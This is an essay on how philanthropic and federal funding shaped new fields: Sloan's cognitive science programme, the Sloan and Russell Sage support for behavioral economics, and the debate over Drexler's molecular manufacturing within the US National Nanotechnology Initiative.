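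In 1960 Miller and the psychologist Jerome Bruner opened the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard with an unrestricted grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Formal programmes in cognitive science appeared at the University of Chicago and Hampshire College in about 1970. Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes* traces the first printed uses of the term "cognitive science" to two books of 1975, and the journal *Cognitive Science* followed in 1977. The field therefore had researchers, a name, a journal and a few degree programmes before Sloan made its main grants.

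### How Sloan chose the subject

By 1976 Sloan had completed a programme in neuroscience that Miller considers highly successful. Two of its vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, thought the next step was to bridge the gap between brain and mind. Universities already used various names for such work, and in Miller's words, "What you called it didn't really matter until 1976". White and Singer needed a label and settled on "cognitive science".

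The foundation could easily have chosen something narrower. Kenneth Klivington, a staff member, had been talking to the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Marvin Minsky and others at MIT, and by 1977 he was considering recommending that the foundation invest in AI. Miller lobbied against this, "shamelessly" by his own account. He argued that the money would go on computers, and that AI was only part of a much larger movement involving at least six disciplines. Critics were also accusing Sloan of becoming part of MIT's endowment, so a programme with a wider constituency suited its officers.

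Miller wrote this account 25 years later, and it describes his own success as a lobbyist, so he may exaggerate his influence. If he is broadly right, the officers decided to fund the study of the mind, and Miller, a psychologist with a stake in the result, did much to decide which disciplines that included.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, suggested spending the money on three-year fellowships for young scientists, awarded by national competition. AI researchers and Chomsky's school disagreed about language, and McCarthy thought funding agencies should stay out of scientific disputes. Fellowships would let young researchers settle the matter by choosing whom to work with. Sloan instead put its large grants into university centres.

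### The 1978 report

Before making those grants, Sloan assembled a committee to describe the state of the field and recommend what to do. It met once, in Kansas City. Miller recalls that everyone knew their own discipline and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, the members became unwilling to judge any discipline but their own. So each summarized one field, and Miller and two co-editors, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker, "patched together" the report.

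The report's only figure was a hexagon with psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy at its corners. Miller regarded the first three as central and the others as peripheral. The committee drew lines between eleven of the fifteen possible pairs of disciplines, each standing for research that already used the tools of both, such as psycholinguistics.

The report also stated an objective that the disciplines supposedly shared. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) quotes it as "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind", along with how the brain realises them. A representation is something in the mind that stands for something else, and a computation transforms representations according to rules. For example, Abelson and the computer scientist Roger Schank had recently built programs that represented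 common experiences as "scripts". The script for a restaurant listed the people involved and the usual order of events. If a story mentions only that a customer ordered fish and later left a tip, a program with this script can infer that the customer ate the fish.

According to the report, this common objective had brought the field into existence. But in the field's early years, some people suspected that cognitive science was a ruse for winning research grants. One conference speaker told the audience to reject that view, but admitted in the same talk that cognitive science did not quite exist yet. The eleven lines on the hexagon are evidence against the cynical view, because researchers were already working across those pairs of disciplines when Sloan arrived. The meeting in Kansas City is evidence against the report's claim, because if six disciplines had been pursuing one objective,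 their experts should have been able to say something about one another's progress. The report seems to have accurately described the links between pairs of disciplines, but the unified field seems to have been a proposal rather than something that already existed.

A second committee of experts reviewed the report, and Sloan accepted it. The foundation then gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. A university could meet this condition by running seminars, even if no one who attended adopted the common objective. An outsider could also check whether a university had met the condition much more easily than whether it had made progress on a theory of the mind.

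### What the programme left behind

Sloan made large grants to several universities to establish research centres, according to *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation. Miller's insider account of the programme gives no total. One grant, to the University of California at San Diego (UCSD), led to a conference at La Jolla in 1979 that was also the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. Sloan also supported the society's third conference, at Berkeley (Cognitive Science Society, 1981), and helped cover the editorial costs of a new journal that published comments from other researchers alongside its articles (Behavioral and Brain Sciences, 1979). It funded three conferences on how to teach the subject as well.

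It is harder to say which of these institutions owed their existence to the money. Schank, Donald Norman, Allan Collins and Eugene Charniak founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977, before Sloan's committee had reported, and Schank, Norman and Collins incorporated the society in 1979. They would probably have continued without the foundation. Sloan more likely increased the speed and scale of what followed, particularly at universities that had no centre before.

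By 1993 more than 40 American universities and colleges had undergraduate programmes in cognitive science. Most relied on staff and courses from other departments, though Brown, MIT and UCSD had dedicated departments. The Cognitive Science Society took over the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1980 and added a second, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, in 2009. It still holds an annual conference, which met in San Francisco in 2025 (*CogSci 2025 Conference Program at a Glance*, 2025).

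Sloan's support did not last. Miller regrets that the foundation "did not follow up this initiative", and remembers interdisciplinary seminars and symposia flourishing for only several years. The foundation also supported other young fields, including behavioral economics, where Eric Wanner began a programme in 1984. Participants in the 1993 workshop thought that undergraduate teaching needed another round of outside funding, and they wanted stronger national agreement on the core of the degree. Stillings reports that the existing programmes overlapped substantially, but teachers had trouble deciding which concepts and methods were essential.

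One of Sloan's smaller grants may have had the clearest scientific result. It went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical School, and Miller credits it with enabling Gazzaniga to start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces mental abilities. In 1989 the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts put $12 million into the field, awarding six institutions $1.2 million each over three years. Pennisi, in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*, described the aim as getting "a new discipline off the ground". The Los Angeles Times reported in *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* that some of the money supported a centre in La Jolla for research on perception, language and memory. Neuroscience had been peripheral in Miller's scheme, but within about ten years its overlap with psychology had its own large funders.

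### Did the disciplines integrate?

Around 1978 many cognitive scientists did share the assumption that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules, much as a computer program does. This assumption began to lose influence soon after Sloan's money arrived. In June 1979 UCSD hosted a small conference that helped revive research on artificial neural networks, which learn by changing the strengths of connections between many simple units and can work without explicit symbols or rules. In 1993 Stillings found that many teachers of undergraduates had trained before such developments and were having to catch up.

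In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) used data on publications and teaching to test whether the disciplines had merged into a coherent field. They recorded the affiliations of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* and analysed which journals it cited and was cited by. They also examined the doctoral subjects of staff in cognitive science programmes and what North American undergraduates had to study. If the field had integrated, the journal should have drawn on all the founding disciplines, and universities should have broadly agreed on what a cognitive scientist needs to know.

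In the journal, psychology had largely absorbed the field, and degree programmes showed "a striking lack of curricular consensus". Bender (2019) notes in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* that the affiliation data covered all 1,020 articles since 2000, and the citation data covered 2000, 2007 and 2014. Anthropology was virtually absent from both datasets. The degree programmes had no staff with a background in anthropology and no compulsory course in it.

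Of the fifteen articles in the journal's 1977 volume, eight came from computer scientists, six from psychologists, and one from authors in both fields. Gentner cites more recent figures from the cognitive scientist Richard Cooper, who counted the fields that authors named when submitting papers (they could name more than one). Psychology appeared on 78.0% of submissions in 2002–2006 and 70.7% in 2015–2019, while AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%.

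Some of this had little to do with Sloan. There are far more psychologists than anthropologists, and many AI researchers now work in companies on problems that do not require a theory of the mind. Others may never have wanted to join a federation. In *Review of "The Mind's New Science" by Howard Gardner*, McCarthy (1986) wrote from the standpoint of AI and complained mainly that Gardner's early history of cognitive science allowed too little autonomy.

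Núñez and colleagues' publication data also begin long after the Sloan seminars had faded, and there is no similar field without such a programme for comparison. The study therefore cannot show that Sloan's money failed, or that different grants would have worked better. It does show that a field can have a society, a journal and dozens of degree programmes without agreeing on what its students should learn. A funder can pay for institutions and popularise a name, as Sloan did, without producing a shared agenda.

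### Was integration the right test?

Most of the published replies dispute the standard that Núñez and colleagues applied, not their data. Bender writes that the data are largely self-explanatory. *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'* (McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) argues that the criteria do not fit the nature of the field, which it describes as thriving in research and education.

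Part of the disagreement is about what the founders wanted. Núñez and colleagues write that the founders meant the new science to have integrated theories. When Gentner asked two of them about this, Norman replied that he had never believed there would be a single coherent view of cognition. Collins said that he and his colleagues had thought AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues, and that a journal on the connections between them would be useful. Both men were recalling their intentions after forty years and responding to a critical article. Miller, who edited the report for Sloan, had evidently hoped for more. In 2003 he wrote that an "original dream of a unified science" still appealed to him, although he had come to prefer the plural, "cognitive sciences". Twenty years earlier, in *A Model Science* in the London Review of Books, he had described the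 field as a federation.

Gentner also argues that integration would have done harm. She compares cognitive scientists to speakers of six languages who meet to solve a common problem. They are unlikely to invent a seventh language, but each can learn one or two of the others. When neural networks returned in the 1980s, the journal and the conference gave them space despite fierce opposition from researchers committed to symbolic models. A field that had settled on one framework might have shut them out. This is a good argument against wanting a single theory, but it is less helpful for judging whether the field has succeeded, because almost any mixture of disciplines could pass as healthy pluralism.

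Bender offers some evidence that cognitive science mixes disciplines more than it appears to. She examined *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which publishes themed collections of articles, and found that 13 of its first 42 collections included anthropological work. However, the editors actively recruit contributions from outside the mainstream, so this count reflects their preferences more than the work of most cognitive scientists. She also points out that citation counts can miss exchange between disciplines. One article in *Cognitive Science* drew more than half of its 51 references from anthropology, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals.

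Howard Gardner, whose history McCarthy had reviewed, still sees promise in the original plan. Gardner (2025), in *The Mind's New Science*, calls a recent book by the linguist George Lakoff and the computer scientist Srini Narayanan an "existence proof" of the synthesis, because it draws on all six disciplines. He says he is not equipped to judge which of the book's claims are sound. Even if they all are, other researchers may not follow Lakoff and Narayanan in combining the disciplines.

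Gentner agrees with Núñez and colleagues that psychology has become too dominant, and thinks this has affected what counts as good work. She writes that reviewers for the journal and the conference should stop insisting that every paper include an experiment on human subjects. A computer simulation without new experiments would have been normal in the journal's first volume, when most articles were about computational models. Sloan had required its grantees to talk to other disciplines, but by the time psychologists made up most of the field, its grants no longer gave anyone a reason to accept another discipline's evidence.

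## The Sloan and Russell Sage Foundations and behavioral economics from 1984

Behavioral economics uses evidence about how people actually think and choose to improve economic theory. In 1984 the Sloan Foundation, which had recently tried to unite six disciplines in cognitive science, began a smaller programme to bring economists and psychologists together. The Russell Sage Foundation, a smaller charity that funds social science, joined in 1986 and continued alone after Sloan left in 1989. For years they backed a small group of researchers who set out to persuade mainstream economists rather than found a rival school. Two of them, Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler, later won Nobel Prizes in economics.

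### Old and new behavioral economics

George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan who surveyed consumers about their attitudes and plans, was using the name "behavioral economics" by 1947, long before the programme began. Herbert Simon developed another version at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1950s. Economists usually assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best. Simon thought people lack the knowledge and mental capacity to do this, a limit he called bounded rationality. In his account they "satisfice", searching until they find something good enough. A person selling a house might take the first offer above a figure set in advance, without working out the odds of a better one. Simon wanted economists to study such procedures and give up the standard model.

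Few did. Svorenčík and Truc (2022) report in *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* that economists mostly cited only one of Simon's papers, the 1955 article closest to their own mathematical style. The economist James Tobin thought Katona had put economists off by disdaining models in which people maximise utility or profit. The Ford Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research sponsored much of the work at Carnegie, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle.

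Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky began from the standard model. Under expected utility theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The outcomes are levels of final wealth. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people instead value gains and losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains. (People also give some probabilities more or less weight than they should.)

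Someone with $50,000 is offered a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100. Under expected utility theory, the person compares having $50,110 with having $49,900, amounts so close that the average gain of $5 should normally make the bet attractive. But if losses count double, the toss is worth half of 110 minus half of 200, or −45, and the person refuses.

Kahneman and Tversky accepted expected utility as the standard of rational choice and denied only that it described real people. Heukelom (2012), in *Three explanations for the Kahneman-Tversky programme of the 1970s*, calls this a "friendly criticism" and counts it among the reasons for their success with economists. Their results were also harder to dismiss than Simon's. Thaler later explained that economists could treat the mistakes of boundedly rational people as random errors that cancel out across a population, but Kahneman and Tversky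 showed that many mistakes run in the same direction and so don't cancel out.

Kahneman and Tversky spent about three years polishing their 1979 paper and preparing answers to objections before sending it to *Econometrica*, a demanding economics journal. Kahneman believed the same paper in a psychology journal would have had little effect on economics, because every social science has "ritual tests of competence" and economists test people on formal theory. He and Tversky had therefore chosen to meet economists' standards several years before any foundation offered to fund the effort.

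### Wanner and the first grants

Eric Wanner, a psychologist, had edited a Harvard University Press series on cognitive science whose advisory board included Kahneman and Tversky. He joined Sloan in 1982. That year, at a meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in Rochester, New York, he asked Kahneman and Tversky over a drink how a foundation could bring psychology and economics together. In a recollection quoted by the Russell Sage Foundation, Kahneman says he told Wanner he doubted that a foundation could "spend a lot of money honestly" on this. He also thought it futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and advised Wanner to look for economists who were willing to be influenced.

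Wanner took the advice. In 1983 Sloan's first grant in the area paid for Thaler, a young economist, to spend a sabbatical year with Kahneman in Vancouver. (Kahneman remembers this as a Russell Sage grant, but Wanner was still at Sloan.) Thaler says that behavioral economics "really crystallized" in his mind that year.

The Vancouver grant, however, gave more time to a collaboration that was already several years old. According to the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), Thaler had been listing behaviour that economics could not explain when he came across Kahneman and Tversky's work in 1976. He arranged to spend 1977–78 in an office near theirs at Stanford, and decided during that year to go "all in".

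The programme that followed in 1984 was broader at first. Svorenčík and Truc write that Sloan planned to advance both Simon's behavioral economics and research on anomalies, meaning behaviour that the standard model rules out. Authors who surveyed the field that year treated the older and newer approaches as equals, and asked whether behavioral economists should "chip away at mainstream" economics or "add on to it". By 1985 Kahneman and Tversky's approach dominated the programme. They had been advising Wanner since before the programme existed, which may partly explain the change.

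*Behavioral economics*, an unsigned set of research notes, quotes at length from Floris Heukelom's 2012 history of the programme. In the quoted passages, the programme's advisory committee held that progress would depend on moving beyond laboratory demonstrations that economists' assumptions were wrong, and wanted researchers to develop and test better economic theories. Albert Rees, Sloan's president and a former Princeton economist, also pressed Wanner to get past criticism of the standard model.

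Simon, whom Wanner had sometimes involved in the programme, wrote to him in January 1986 to object that it took "too seriously" the economists' belief that models come first and empirical work afterwards. He said that considerable evidence already existed, but mainstream economists ignored it in favour of "armchair model building". The committee wanted psychologists' findings in a form that economists already accepted, while Simon wanted economists to accept other kinds of evidence.

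### Choosing anomalies economists would recognise

In 1985 Kahneman, Thaler and Wanner decided to promote research on financial markets. Bhide, in *Richard Thaler & Co*, calls this a strategic choice. Economists often considered financial markets the most efficient, and so the least likely to show the effects of irrational behaviour. If psychology mattered there, economists would find it hard to deny that it mattered in other markets.

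Finance also offered better data. Kahneman and Tversky's studies typically asked a few hundred people what they would do in hypothetical situations, and many economists distrust such answers. Researchers in finance could use hundreds of thousands of recorded share prices. Believers in efficient markets had already built large databases, along with models of the return a share should earn given its risk. Behavioral economists could use both to look for exceptions.

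The January effect is an example. Researchers had found that some shares earned unusually high returns in January. In an efficient market, traders who knew this would buy in December, raising prices early and removing the effect. The finding was very legible because an economist could see the problem without knowing any psychology. But this also let researchers do without much psychology. Bhide notes that the psychological theory behind behavioral finance remained thin, and that Thaler sometimes reported anomalies without trying to explain them.

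Critics attacked the programme's work early on, at a University of Chicago conference on the behavioral foundations of economic theory, which Heukelom dates to June 1986 and Wanner remembered as 1985. Wanner recalled that finance economists such as Merton Miller tried to laugh behavioral finance "out of existence".

The published exchange from Chicago led Thaler to start a column called "Anomalies" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which economists in every specialty read. He published fourteen columns between 1987 and 1991. They typically described a finding that contradicted standard theory, then offered a modified model that included some psychology. Kahneman credits these columns and Thaler's work on finance with making the field respectable. The group also avoided specialist journals. Neither Kahneman nor Thaler published in the *Journal of Behavioral Economics*, where much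 of the older tradition's work appeared.

However, the group did not adopt all of economists' standards. Experimental economists, who test theories with volunteers in laboratories, insist on paying subjects according to their choices and never deceiving them. In 1979 two of them, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to explain away preference reversal, a puzzle in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. One of the thirteen possible explanations they listed was that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, whom subjects might suspect of tricking them. Grether and Plott paid their own subjects and ran the study outside any psychological setting, but the reversals persisted.

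In February 1988 the two foundations brought experimental economists and psychologists together at the California Institute of Technology, hoping they would test whether anomalies survived in markets. Svorenčík (2016), in *The Sidney Siegel Tradition*, calls this hope naive because the two groups had such different ideas of how to run an experiment. The working group did not meet again.

*Behavioral Science and its Social Problems* (Valasek 2022) uses Russell Sage's archives to show that the programme involved more people than Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler, the focus of the familiar story. Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist who had studied how pigeons divide their choices between two levers, organised another, more productive working group on how people weigh the present against the future. In 1988 he told its members to make economists and the rest of the world pay attention to behavioral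 economics.

The standard model assumed that people discount the future at a constant rate. Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days should therefore prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 today. But people often switch to the smaller sum when it is available immediately. The psychiatrist George Ainslie had seen that Herrnstein's pigeon research implied this sort of pattern, with the value of a reward rising steeply as it gets close. Valasek finds that the group spent much of its time criticising the standard model, despite Rees's wish to move on. But its research also supplied alternatives. David Laibson, who developed an influential economic model of people's tendency to switch to immediate rewards, credits Herrnstein as an inspiration.

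### From policy research to summer schools

In 1992 Russell Sage closed the original programme. Wanner wrote to the participants that the programme had so far mainly shown "systematic exceptions" to standard models, though it had also produced a few hypotheses to explain them. The foundation's trustees now wanted the field to contribute to social policy. Some participants thought this premature, because researchers did not yet understand how individual mistakes affected whole markets.

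The trustees set up a Behavioral Economics Roundtable instead of choosing the policy problems themselves, and gave it about $100,000 a year to spend more or less as it wished. The programme's participants elected its ten initial members, who included Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler, as well as established economists such as George Akerlof and Thomas Schelling. The Roundtable spent the money mainly on bringing young scholars into the field. Thaler says he deliberately stayed away from policy in these years because he wanted people to see the field as scientific rather than political.

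Kahneman suggested a summer school, and the first one took place in 1994. Roundtable members taught about thirty advanced graduate students and junior academics for two weeks. Most of them could not have studied the subject at their own universities, because few offered courses in it. They also met others who were considering the same risky career. Former students include Laibson, Sendhil Mullainathan and Terrance Odean, who all became prominent in the field.

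Colin Camerer called Russell Sage's spending, dollar for dollar, "the best social-science investment any foundation has ever made", but he was not a neutral judge, since he had helped organise the first school. The school attracted excellent students who were already interested in behavioral economics, and some of them would surely have succeeded without it.

### Money and a sense of mission

Heukelom argues that the programme's main contribution was the "sense of mission" it gave researchers, rather than its relatively modest resources. He attributes this partly to Wanner, who carefully balanced psychologists and economists so that neither group felt dominated. He also credits good timing and the foundations' willingness to keep supporting a small group until it succeeded, a strategy he traces to Warren Weaver at the Rockefeller Foundation.

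The sums were small. Russell Sage put $8.3 million into behavioral economics between 1986 and about 2011, less than the McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Trusts put into cognitive neuroscience in 1989. Wanner told the American Academy of Political and Social Science that Russell Sage was always more "idea limited" than "money limited". But Valasek found that nearly half of the foundation's research budget went to the behavioral economics programme soon after Wanner became president in 1986. Young researchers probably took a commitment on that scale as a sign that support would last, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the sense of mission.

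Thaler had his sense of mission by 1978, before he had any Sloan money. Many older behavioral economists were just as determined to change economics, and some helped found a society and journals to do so, but their determination was not enough to give them much influence on the mainstream. The programme's most distinctive contribution may have been the regular contact it arranged between researchers and the younger economists it brought in. Bhide points out that nobody had built a similar network around the older approach.

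Heukelom thinks it would be wrong to assume that the field would have developed anyway, since Sloan and Russell Sage supported work that ordinary research funders would not. That is a good reason to believe the programme sped up the field's development, but weaker evidence that the field would have failed without it, because prospect theory and the partnership with Thaler already existed. Economists were also becoming more interested in empirical work by the end of the 1980s, which would have helped behavioral economists whoever funded them.

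### Success or absorption

On one reading, behavioral economics succeeded by meeting other economists' standards. According to De Vroey and Pensieroso (2021), theoretical economists from around the 1980s expected mathematical language, models in which everyone's choices fit together in equilibrium, and explanations that began with individual decisions. Behavioral economists could change an assumption about individuals and keep the rest. In a panel of eminent economists, 93% agreed that behavioral insights predict important market outcomes that fully rational models miss.

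The failure of the older approach seems to support this reading. *Behavioral economics* treats it as a kind of control group, but it is a poor one. Simon challenged economists when they were growing more confident in their models, whereas Kahneman and Tversky reached them when several of those models were in trouble. Simon also moved on to artificial intelligence and cognitive science and left no stable community of behavioral economists behind. His refusal to compromise probably hurt him, but so did the timing and the lack of a lasting community.

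Critics argue that economics absorbed behavioral economics but not its more radical version. If the maximising model remains the standard of rationality, any departure from it looks like a mistake. Yet Simon's house seller, who takes the first good-enough offer, may be behaving sensibly given how little anyone can know about future buyers. Bhide similarly complains that behavioral economists neglected uncertainty. Many of their models describe people who know they want a comfortable retirement but lack the willpower to save, rather than people who do not know what they will want in thirty years.

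Citations support the claim that behavioral economists neglected the older work. Truc found that they very rarely cite anything from before Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, and that even the new group's articles of the 1980s mostly ignored the earlier research. Heukelom's doctoral thesis, *Kahneman and Tversky and the making of behavioral economics* (2009), notes that the field claimed Simon as part of its heritage in the 2000s but kept firmly to Kahneman and Tversky's framework. The title of Ross (2022), *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*, suggests that psychology as a discipline may not have gained much either.

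According to a later argument, absorption is the final stage of success. If ordinary economists now use psychological assumptions whenever these improve their predictions, then all economists have become behavioral and the separate programme is over. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, accepts much of this. He denies that the field was a revolution and says it returned economics to the way Adam Smith practised it. Absorption is a good result for someone who wanted to amend the standard model, but it would have disappointed Simon.

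The absorption is also incomplete. From 2018 to 2022 Sloan supported another project in the area, and NOMIS Foundation's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior* explains that many departments still gave behavioral economics too little space in their core courses. Little research in macroeconomics used its methods or findings. The project's backers had an interest in pointing to unfinished work, but these gaps are specific and count against the claim that all economists have become behavioral.

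When the field finally turned to policy, Thaler and his colleagues again tried to reassure their audience. Many economists believed that consumers are the best judges of their own interests, so Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed "nudges", which change how choices are presented without removing any options. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension automatically but let them opt out. Governments widely adopted the idea after Thaler and Sunstein published *Nudge* in 2008. In 2022 George Loewenstein, an original member of the Roundtable, and the psychologist Nick Chater argued that such measures had produced "disappointingly modest" results and had drawn attention away from changes to the systems in which people choose.

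## Nanotechnology before and after US federal funding, 1986–2015

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word famous in 1986 with a popular book, *Engines of Creation*. He used it more narrowly, for machines that would build products atom by atom. In 2000 the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which used the word for research on almost any structure between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres across. Congress provided about $20.9 billion for such work over fiscal years 2001–2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). Little if any of it paid for the machines Drexler had proposed.

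### Machines that build atom by atom

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman said in a lecture that the principles of physics did not seem to rule out "maneuvering things atom by atom" (*The Nanotechnology Revolution*, The New Atlantis). Scientists took little notice, and *Apostolic Succession* (Toumey, 2005) found only seven citations of the lecture in scientific journals from the 1960s and 1970s.

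Drexler began developing similar ideas before he knew of Feynman's lecture, and his first paper on them, in 1981, drew on biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to join small molecules into proteins. Drexler suggested that people could learn to design new proteins, use them to make better tools, and eventually build "assemblers". An assembler would add a few atoms at a time to the surface of an object, and could in principle make almost any stable structure. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* illustrates the idea with a "meat machine" the size of a microwave oven that would turn grass clippings into beef in two hours by rearranging their molecules, as cattle do.

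Tiny machines can make large things only if there are many of them, so Drexler imagined assemblers that build more assemblers. If one took an hour to copy itself and every copy did the same, there would be nearly 17 million after a day. He warned that such machines could escape human control and that governments could use them to make weapons. The blog post *National Nanotechnology 'Disarmament' Initiative* (2004) quotes him predicting a military revolution "greater than the transition from hand-made spears to mass-produced guns".

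Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to promote the idea, and private donors kept the small field going. Some eminent scientists were interested. The physicist Steven Chu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, gave the main speech at the institute's conference in November 1998, and MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a programme packed with prestigious names. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-like molecules of carbon. He called himself "a fan of Eric" and gave Drexler's books to influential people at Rice. The protein designer Carl Pabo told Toumey that Drexler's 1981 paper had been a key motivation.

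Most researchers who worked at this scale, however, did not build on Drexler's work. Six leading scientists told Toumey that Drexler had not influenced their research. They included Heinrich Rohrer, who co-invented a microscope that can image and move single atoms, and Don Eigler, who first used one to arrange atoms. Eigler added that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". Drexler had popularised the word "nanotechnology" and had a large public following, but few laboratories were working on his agenda when large-scale federal funding began.

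### A definition by size

The Initiative began with staff at several government agencies, who started meeting in November 1996 to compare their work on very small structures. In March 1999 their working group proposed an initiative with a budget of half a billion dollars for fiscal year 2001, according to *A Matter of Size* (2006), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. President Clinton announced the programme at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000 and quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms "one by one, the way we want them". Spending in the first year was $464 million.

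The Initiative has no research budget of its own. Each agency chooses projects that suit its own mission, pays for them and reports the total, so the government needed a rule for what to count. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) reproduces the White House budget office's rule, which covers research on atoms, molecules and very large molecules, at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres, that aims to understand or use the new properties materials have at that size.

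The agencies' plans included stronger materials, molecular electronics, biological sensors, quantum computing and the "lab-on-a-chip", a tiny device that performs chemical tests. Many chemists, physicists and biologists were already doing research of this kind. Products later labelled nanotechnology included faster computer processors, clear sunscreen and stain-resistant clothing, none of which require a machine that places atoms.

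The wording did not exclude Drexler's machines. One of the Initiative's "Grand Challenges" was to design and make materials that were correct down to the single molecule. But under this definition his proposal was one distant possibility alongside dozens of established lines of research, and no agency's mission required it.

Gallo (2009), in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, offers a reason for the breadth. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which led the Initiative and spent about a third of its money in 2001, was weak when Congress created it in 1950. To survive, it learned to present basic research as a source of public benefits and to win supporters by funding grants, facilities and research centres across many disciplines. Defining nanotechnology by size suited that strategy because it gave researchers in most of the natural sciences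 a reason to back the same programme.

### The study Congress dropped

In 2003 Congress set out to put the Initiative into law. Peterson told the House Science Committee that molecular manufacturing, as supporters now called Drexler's proposal, could make goods without pollution. The committee's bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. If it was, the reviewers would have estimated when it might become possible on a commercial scale and recommended a research agenda.

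President Bush signed the final *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* in December. It authorised $3.7 billion over four years, as Government Executive's *Nanotechnology bill called 'historic'* (2003) reported, but required only a study of "molecular self-assembly". According to a 2004 article in The New Atlantis that is sympathetic to Drexler, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, admitted that it had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes the association's president, Mark Modzelewski, whose explanation was that scientists, and ultimately Congress, had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

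The change of wording removed the difficult question of feasibility. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice. Manufacturers already used it to make membranes and medical sensors, so nobody doubted that it was feasible. But simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If each part has a one in 10,000 chance of going in wrongly, 99% of objects with 100 parts will be perfect, but fewer than one in 20,000 objects with 100,000 parts will be. Drexler proposed building things with vastly more parts than that, so a study of self-assembly could not show whether his machines would work.

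Congress dropped the study of whether Drexler's machines were possible, but the final Act still directed reviewers to consider the safety of "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices", the danger he had made famous.

The New Atlantis argues that politicians thought all along that they were paying for Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Representative Michael Burgess, for example, told the House in November 2003 that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Speeches like this show the idea helped to sell the programme. They are weaker evidence of why members voted for it, since the Act's text is much more about industrial competitiveness and American leadership.

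### Fear of alarm, or sound chemistry?

Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argued that the prospect of building with atoms had made "nanotechnology" an exciting word, so specialists in many fields stretched it to cover any technology with nanoscale features. In his account, they formed a funding coalition whose leaders misunderstood the original idea, distrusted its promise, and feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their grants. He said these leaders responded by trying to narrow the word to exclude only the idea that had made it popular.

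Drexler thought the Initiative's leaders had tried to calm the public by declaring molecular manufacturing impossible. The timing fits his account. In April 2000, three months after Clinton's speech, the software entrepreneur Bill Joy published a widely read article in *Wired* about the danger of self-replicating machines. Some researchers certainly wanted to keep their distance from Drexler. Stan Williams, who ran a research group at Hewlett-Packard, told Toumey that he had spent "a huge amount" of energy over 15 years separating himself from Drexler in people's minds. According to an unnamed source in the blog post that carried Drexler's military warning, an Initiative official tried to have Drexler uninvited from a conference.

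These people may have feared bad publicity and also been right about the science. Smalley, by then Drexler's best-known critic, argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to hold and guide every atom near a forming bond. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, too few would fit, and the atoms they carried would tend to stick to them. Drexler replied that assemblers, like ribosomes, would not need such fingers because they would bring whole reactive molecules together in chosen positions.

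Smalley accepted the comparison with living cells but thought it counted against Drexler, because biological machines work in water, which limits what they can make. He also denied that pushing two molecules together mechanically would reliably produce the intended reaction. Their exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 and did not settle their disagreement. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children", which somewhat supports Drexler's claim about motives.

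Smalley's own research fell within the Initiative's definition, so he had something to lose from public alarm. But Garfinkel (1990) had challenged the technical details of Drexler's proposal a decade before the Initiative existed. The physicist Richard Jones raised another difficulty in comments on Adam Keiper's post for The New Atlantis from around the start of 2010. Jones wrote that Drexler had begun with biological machines, but that the later designs looked like ordinary gears and cogs shrunk to molecular size. The machines in cells work on quite different principles, because physics in water at that scale is so unlike the physics of everyday objects.

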